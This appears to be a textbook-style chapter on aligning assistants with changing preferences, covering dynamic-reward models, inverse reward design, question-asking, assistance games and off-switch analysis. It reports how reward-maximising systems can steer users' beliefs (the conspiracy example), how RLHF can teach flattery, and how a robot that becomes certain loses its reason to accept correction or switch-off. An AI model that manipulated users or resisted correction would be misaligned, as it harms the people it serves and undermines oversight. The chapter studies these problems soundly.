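People can make a familiar choice differently depending on when they make it. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered employees in Amsterdam a free snack for the following week, either fruit or something like a chocolate bar or crisps. They approached some employees just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and varied the delivery time in the same way, making four groups of 50. When the snack arrived, each person could choose again.

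People chose more unhealthy snacks for a time when they would be hungry. A stable preference can explain this, because chocolate can be worth more to a hungry person. The designer only has to include hunger in the state. But people who were hungry when they chose also picked more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who had just eaten. That hunger would have passed by then, so a reward that depends on how hungry they are when they eat can't explain the difference. If a shopping assistant took Ana's weekly order at five in the afternoon, hours after lunch, the order would partly reflect how hungry she was at that moment.

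When the snacks arrived, people chose unhealthy ones far more often than they had in advance. Read and van Leeuwen explain this by the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure, much as with Ben's biscuits. Their study doesn't show which of the two choices an assistant should follow. It also varied hunger only through the time of day, so it can't separate the effect of hunger from that of anything else that makes people want chocolate at five o'clock.

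In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot's answers straight after a conversation, and again when a related email suggests that they may have acted on the advice. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. When their ratings of relevance, accuracy and clarity changed, they also mostly fell.

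The numbers are small, and trust was the only one of the five measures that changed significantly ($p = 0.045$). With five independent tests, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the result was not significant ($p = 0.068$). The test gives that p-value when only four people have changed, all in the same direction, so a few users may account for much of the pattern.

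It is also unclear how much of this was a change in what people wanted. One participant relied on the chatbot's answer when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then found out that the policy no longer applied. That person had presumably wanted a correct answer all along, and the second rating was better informed. The study gives developers a good reason to collect later judgements, because a preference model trained on first impressions would learn to reward answers like the one about the policy.

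### Transformative experiences

For some choices, neither waiting nor asking may help. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses people deciding whether to have a first child. The standard way to decide rationally is to assign each outcome a value, weight it by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Many people think the value of becoming a parent depends largely on what it will be like for them. According to Paul, nobody can know this until they have had a child, just as nobody can know the taste of a fruit unlike any they have eaten, so they can't assign the outcome a value.

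Becoming a parent also tends to change what people care about. Someone who now values travel and quiet may not value either very much a year later. So even if they could foresee what parenthood would be like, they would have to decide whether to judge it by their current preferences or by the ones they would acquire.

Paul argues that a person's present preferences about what their life will be like can't settle such a choice in the standard way. She doesn't deny that people can choose, or that a medical or moral reason can settle the matter. She also proposes that people can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

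The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat their future values as one more thing they are uncertain about. Suppose someone concludes from the experience of similar people that they have a 70% chance of valuing parenthood at 10 and a 30% chance of valuing it at −5. The expected value is 5.5, so if they value remaining childless at 4, they should have a child. They can do this calculation without knowing what parenthood is like.

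This seems a good answer to the part of Paul's argument about unknown experiences. Paul objects that people who decide this way put aside their own point of view and treat themselves as members of a statistical group. The change in preferences is harder to deal with, because the calculation assumes that the future parent's values are the ones that count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew suggests giving weight to a person's past, present and future values. But somebody then has to choose the weights, and data about the person's behaviour cannot determine them.

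### Rewards that change and assistants that change them

An assistant faces the same question with an added difficulty, because its own actions can affect which preferences a person ends up with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to include this. Their *dynamic-reward* model has a family of reward functions $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $\theta$ now stands for the person's state of mind. The dynamics cover both the environment and the person:

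$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. To begin with, Bob rates each day of this content at −100. A single day of it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates further days at 100. Suppose that a day without it is worth 0 to him in either state of mind. The designer has to decide whose ratings to add up:

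$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}, \qquad U_{\text{current}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}, \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H},$$

where $\theta_0$ is Bob's state of mind at the start, $\theta_t$ his state of mind on each day, and $\theta_H$ his state of mind at the end.

| Days of conspiracy content | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
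| 2 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 5 | −500 | 300 | 500 |

*Total value of showing Bob the content every day, compared with 0 for leaving him alone.*

Over two days, Bob's initial preferences count against the content, his final preferences count in favour of it, and his current preferences are evenly balanced. Over five days, a system that maximises the sum of his current ratings will change his preferences to favour the content, because four days of good ratings outweigh one day of bad ratings. It can do this without a goal of manipulating anybody, because Bob's mind is part of the environment that it can change to get more reward.

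Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already come close to these objectives. A recommender system trained on clicks over a long period adds up current ratings, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. RLHF is more like using final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. These comparisons depend on some simplifications, but they plausibly explain why language models learn to flatter.

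Using the initial preferences looks safer, but it can lead a system to undo changes in what people want. Ana's robot takes roughly this approach when it infers $\hat r$ in the old kitchen and maximises it in the new one. If $\hat r$ includes a reward for Ana enjoying her morning espresso, the robot has a reason to tempt her back to coffee. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Similarly, if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences and later lost interest, the system would draw him back in.

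An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can also be rewarded for changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. The assistant urges him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he rates every day of his new life at −10.

Adding $\theta$ to the state lets a single fixed reward function cover every version of the person. This simplifies the notation but doesn't determine which version should judge the result. The numbers in the table don't determine this either, because the same numbers could describe piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. A child might hate the lessons at first and later love them, and many parents would approve of that.

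Another possible remedy is to have the system plan over a shorter period. Converting Bob takes more than two days to become worthwhile under his current preferences, so a system that plans only one day ahead would not convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be before, a system that maximises current ratings and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. But planning over a short period has its own dangers. A clickbait headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, and only a system that plans beyond today can take that loss of trust into account.

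They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious, which is one of their own, allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. From the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. Under this rule, Ana's robot can descale the kettle, which suits her whether or not she ever takes up coffee again, but it probably can't sell the espresso machine. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

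These are toy examples in which the designer knows every version of the person and what would happen if the system did nothing. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. However, the designer's full knowledge strengthens the negative result, because the two Bobs still disagree even when the designer has nothing left to learn about either of them.

### Judging an assistant by its role

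All these objectives measure success by some version of the person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues instead that an AI system working for one person in a particular role should meet the standard appropriate to that role. For a general-purpose assistant, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, people's preferences are evidence of what the standard requires.

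They point out that developers already do something similar. The people who compare answers for RLHF are usually judging which one better meets a criterion such as harmlessness, not choosing an answer for themselves. A model trained on their comparisons therefore learns an approximation of that criterion, even if people call it a preference model.

This approach has an advantage when the person's preferences give no clear answer. We don't have to decide whether Bob's earlier or later preferences take priority to say that a good assistant wouldn't turn a client into a conspiracy theorist, even if the client would later be grateful. The approach also gives some guidance about Ana's tiles. Even if she has no preference to discover, an assistant can show her a fair range of samples and avoid steering her towards the ones that are easiest to order.

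A good assistant does what the client wants, so an assistant that tries to behave like one must still decide which preference to follow when the client's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to ignore that and order her some fast food. A waiter would bring her the food, while a dietitian might remind her of her earlier request. People who agree that an assistant should behave like a good assistant may well disagree about which of these it should resemble.

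Someone also has to write the standards, and a company that sells assistants has an interest in standards that make customers spend more. If the company decides what an ideal assistant is, appealing to that ideal protects Ana less than appealing to her own wishes. If the system instead learns the standards from comparisons, it can misapply them to unfamiliar cases, just as preference models do with people's tastes.

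The standards also come from past situations. People developed them for human assistants, who go home in the evening and forget most of what they saw. No settled custom yet covers when an assistant that remembers every coffee Ana ever drank should mention what it remembers.

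## Planning and asking when the past does not settle the matter

When the rewards that fit Ana's record differ on which action is best, her robot can look for an action that is acceptable under every one of those rewards, or it can ask her.

### A written reward as evidence

A written reward can leave as much undecided as a person's behaviour does. Suppose the company that built Ana's robot wrote a reward that deducts 1 point per step, to encourage short routes, and tested it in flats with bare floors. Nobody thought about rugs, so the reward gives them a weight of zero. Ana's new hall has a cream rug, and a robot that follows the written reward literally will drive across it.

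Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments she had in mind. They assume that she probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour there. If $\tilde\theta$ holds the weights she wrote and $\theta$ the weights that represent what she wants, the posterior is

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top F(\tilde\theta)\big)}{\sum_{\theta'} \exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top F(\theta')\big)}\; P(\theta).$$

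$F(\theta')$ is the list of feature totals a robot would collect in the designer's environment if it planned with the weights $\theta'$. $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The sum covers every reward she could have written. This is the Boltzmann model again, with the designer choosing among rewards.

In a flat without rugs, the rug total is zero whatever she writes. The rug's weight therefore cancels out of the fraction, and the robot's belief about rugs does not change from its prior, so the zero in the written reward is not evidence that she is indifferent to rugs.

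The sum is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of rewards or use a shortcut based on maximum entropy IRL. In the shortcut, they compute how the written reward would make a robot behave in the designer's environment, then treat that behaviour as if it were $\beta$ human demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst candidate

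Suppose the robot considers rug weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. The direct route takes six steps and crosses two squares of rug, while the way round takes ten steps. The direct route is therefore worth −26, −6 or 14, depending on the weight, and the way round is always worth −10. The direct route's average is −6, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Averaging over the candidate weights gives the same plan as using their average, which here is the zero the company wrote, so the uncertainty does not change the robot's route.

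Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the trajectory $\xi$ whose worst score is highest:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{\theta}\; \theta^\top F(\xi),$$

where $F(\xi)$ holds the trajectory's feature totals and the minimum is over rewards sampled from the posterior. Under this rule, the robot goes round the rug, because −10 is better than −26. The planner can also take the minimum separately at each step, which was much more reliable in their preliminary tests. A single sample then needs to have a bad weight for only one type of terrain, not for every type at once.

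The worst case also depends on each candidate reward's zero point. Adding 100 to every trajectory's reward under one candidate doesn't change how the trajectories rank under it, but that candidate may no longer give the worst case. The researchers therefore have to choose a common reference point. If the starting state counts as zero under every candidate, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the usual results in the designer's environment count as zero, the robot tries to reproduce those results. The second choice did best in the preliminary tests, probably because the test maps still allowed routes much like the familiar ones.

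### Lavaland

The main experiment used a gridworld called Lavaland, in which a robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava when it took the written reward literally and when it used inverse reward design with the cautious planner.

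In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava, and the inferred rewards led it to avoid lava much more often. In another version, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one preferred the square that both sensors identified as the target.

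In the harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator, and each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the cautious robot still avoided lava well. All the methods did much worse when she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it could label a lava square as a target before the robot assessed the danger.

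The cautious planner avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. The planner also offers no protection if the true reward is missing from the candidates. If Ana's robot considered only rug weights of 0 and 10, the direct route would be worth at least −6 and the robot would drive over the rug. In Lavaland, describing terrain by its red, green and blue values would probably cause this problem, because no weighted sum of three colours is likely to represent what the designer wants.

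*Inverse Reward Design* predicts that follow-up questions to the designer will be essential, but leaves them to later work. One example is *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which combines cautious planning with repeated batches of queries.

### When a question is worth its cost

Ana hasn't made coffee for weeks, and a charity is collecting household goods today. Suppose giving away her espresso machine is worth 10 if she wants it gone and −30 if she doesn't, and interrupting her with a question is worth −1. If $p$ is the probability that she wants it gone, giving it away without asking is worth $10p - 30(1-p)$. Asking is worth $10p - 1$, because the robot then gives the machine away only if she says yes.

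| Probability that she wants it gone | Give it away | Ask first | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −28 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| 97% | 8.8 | 8.7 | 0 |

Asking is the best option when the probability is between 10% and about 96.7%. The upper limit is high because a wrong guess loses 30 times as many points as a question. A worst-case planner would leave the machine where it is as long as Ana wants to keep it under at least one candidate reward. When the probability is 70%, that planner would give up 6 points by not asking.

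These figures assume that her answer is always right. If it is right only 80% of the time, asking at 70% is worth 2.8 instead of 6. Robots can make this problem worse by asking questions that are hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) reports that volume removal, a popular way of choosing comparisons, often showed people two almost identical robot movements. Robots learned faster when they chose the question whose answer should give the most information, given the person's ability to answer it. Users of simulated robots and of a real Fetch robot also found these questions easier.

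The stakes should affect how readily a system asks, but they can disappear when a designer uses a fixed scale. *PACT* (2026), a method for household-style collaboration with robots, trains one version of its asking policy with these rewards, where $c$ is the cost of a question:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | $1-c$ | $-c$ |
| Don't ask | −1 | 1 |

For each decision taken separately, this policy should ask only if the probability that a question is needed exceeds $(1+c)/3$. Even if questions carried no penalty, it should not ask at a 30% risk of error, because asking unnecessarily forfeits the point for correctly acting alone. By contrast, Ana's robot should ask about the espresso machine at a risk of only 4%. *PACT* also limits the number of questions per day, so the robot may have none left when a high-stakes decision comes up.

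If Ana is in a meeting and can't answer, the robot could put the machine in a cupboard. Suppose this is worth 7 if she wants it gone and −1 if she doesn't. With a 70% chance that she wants it gone, the expected value is 4.6, nearly as much as asking, and the robot can still do what she wants once it finds out. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses this situation, assuming that the agent learns the true reward only after some delay. The best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of possible rewards later.

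### Corrections across many tasks

Ana can also help by correcting mistakes as they come up. In the repeated IRL of Amin and colleagues, the person demonstrates the best policy whenever the agent proposes one whose loss exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate weights shaped like an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension per weight.

The agent plans with the weights at the centre of the ellipsoid. A demonstration that beats its plan shows that the true weights lie in one particular half, so the algorithm discards the other half and fits the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With $d$ weights, each mistake reduces the volume to at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ of what it was. Weights very close to the true ones always survive, which puts a floor under the volume. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

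$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

This limit holds for any number of tasks in any order, including tasks with new dynamics, so it is an unusually strong guarantee about new situations. But it can be large. With ten weights between −1 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about 1,065 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that if an adversary picks the tasks, the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for every algorithm.

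The agent can learn far faster if it chooses the tasks. By changing the known part of the reward and seeing when the person's behaviour switches, it can run a binary search on all the unknown weights at once. Seven demonstrations are enough to find each weight to within 0.01. (Villin and colleagues pursue a similar aim by choosing the dynamics.)

These results assume that the intrinsic reward is fixed, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the agent knows each task's dynamics. The person must also notice every mistake above the threshold and demonstrate the best alternative, and Ana may not do either reliably. The limit on mistakes does not guarantee that the agent finds the true weights, since the tasks may never reveal them. A slightly inconvenient shelf and a fire also count as one mistake each, as long as the loss from each exceeds $\varepsilon$. This is less worrying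 if Ana checks the plan before the robot carries it out, but in the version for single trajectories she corrects the robot after it has acted.

### Assistance games

Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, in which the person and the robot both act and both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward, but both know the prior over possible rewards. Since both benefit if the robot learns the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask. If the robot learns that Ana wants coffee, its goal becomes getting coffee for her rather than having coffee itself.

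In one example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to a person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and hers is 0.49. If she only considers her own two items, she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to act this way infers that $\theta$ is below a half, estimates it at 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her.

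The person would rather have 50 paperclips and 50 staples, worth 50 to her. If she makes one of each herself, she loses 0.02 on her own items but can show the robot that she is nearly indifferent between them. Her best demonstration therefore differs from what she would do alone.

This works only if the robot knows that Ana is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that what a robot should learn from one action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if their preferences had been different. If Ana makes one of each because she is bored, a robot that expects teaching will learn something false about her preferences.

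Assistance games were long limited to toy problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person sees the blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the blueprint. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. One part of its neural network predicts which blocks belong where, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

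With a simulated person, the assistant placed about 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. When a participant broke a wrongly placed block, the assistant often removed similar mistakes elsewhere.

The quality of the assistant depended on the model of the person. Models that only maximised reward, including one close to Boltzmann-rational, predicted real players' actions badly and built much too fast. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment doesn't show how the assistant would perform on an entirely different kind of building.

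### Becoming confident too early

A robot has a reason to accept correction only while it thinks it might be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies a robot that can either act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is 70% sure that the espresso machine is the right choice, acting is worth −2, while letting Ana decide is worth 7, assuming that waiting has no downside and she always decides correctly. If the robot is 100% sure, both options are worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. If Ana sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain expects to lose by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

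A robot can become certain of something false. Suppose that Ana is afraid of pressure cookers, but the robot considers only an object's weight and how often she uses it. Because she keeps her other heavy pans by the hob, the robot is 99% sure that she wants the pressure cooker there too. With the same stakes as before, it values acting at 9.6 and asking at 8.9, so it doesn't ask. If the true probability is 50%, acting is worth −10.

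Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated this kind of error in *Should Robots be Obedient?* A person gave orders with occasional mistakes, and a robot inferred her reward from the orders and decided whether to obey. When its model had the right features, the robot eventually did better than one that always obeyed, because it could correct her mistakes. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient one. When the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient one. So if the designer is unsure what matters to Ana, it is safer to include too many features than too few.

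They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each would be the best action under a reward fitted to that order alone. If the robot has the right features, each order nearly always should pass. If Ana tells the robot to put a heavy pan she uses every day in the garage, there may be no weights on heaviness and use that explain the order. Repeated failures suggest that the robot should keep obeying. The test improved results in simulations with missing features and did not worsen them in the others. But it can detect a missing feature only if that feature affects the early orders, and Ana may not mention her fear until she sees the pressure cooker.

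More evidence won't necessarily solve the problem. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a system with a wrong prior or reward model may never converge on the truth, and can therefore lose its reason to accept correction.

### Whether language-model agents ask

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. A question may lead to a better result three messages later, but the person comparing replies doesn't see that result. An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts this separately from asking and from failing to notice that anything is missing.

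Training can make agents ask more. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions on the IN3 benchmark. It correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time, including when the instruction was already complete. The second figure is more informative because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure while asking unnecessary questions about clear requests.

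Agents must also know what to ask about. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would improve if they received the information they requested. When goals were incomplete or ambiguous, this information would raise success by 15.3 percentage points, but it would do little to prevent agents from breaking constraints. Agents did over 33 points worse when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous, and the requested information would narrow that gap by only 0.1 points. Perhaps an agent can easily tell that it has no destination for a flight, but has no sign that the traveller can't fly overnight. Agents may therefore fail to ask about the wishes that people are least likely to mention.

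Questions also fail when people don't yet know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models as shopping assistants. All did well when given the full preferences at the start, but did worse when they had to discover them through conversation. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 57.0% of the time when questions could reveal every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences emerged only through other actions. The users' past ratings hardly helped, but full descriptions of the products mentioned in conversation helped substantially. Ana's assistant may therefore learn more about her taste in tiles by showing her some than by asking what she likes or reading her old orders.

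Asking more questions doesn't always help. In the software tasks of *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more, partly because the extra answers added irrelevant information. A model trained to ask questions that mattered and that users could answer had the same success rate as GPT-5, but asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *LHAW* (2026) also measures the improvement per question, and varies how burdensome agents believe a question to be.

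There is much less evidence on how many questions people will put up with. The users in *Asking What Matters* were simulated, so they couldn't get tired or quit. The people who answered so many contextual feature queries had agreed to take part in a study, and someone coming home from work may be less patient. The penalty for asking a question in the espresso example is therefore a guess, and it affects the decision a lot. If the penalty for interrupting Ana is 5 points instead of 1, the robot should ask only when the probability is between 50% and about 83%.
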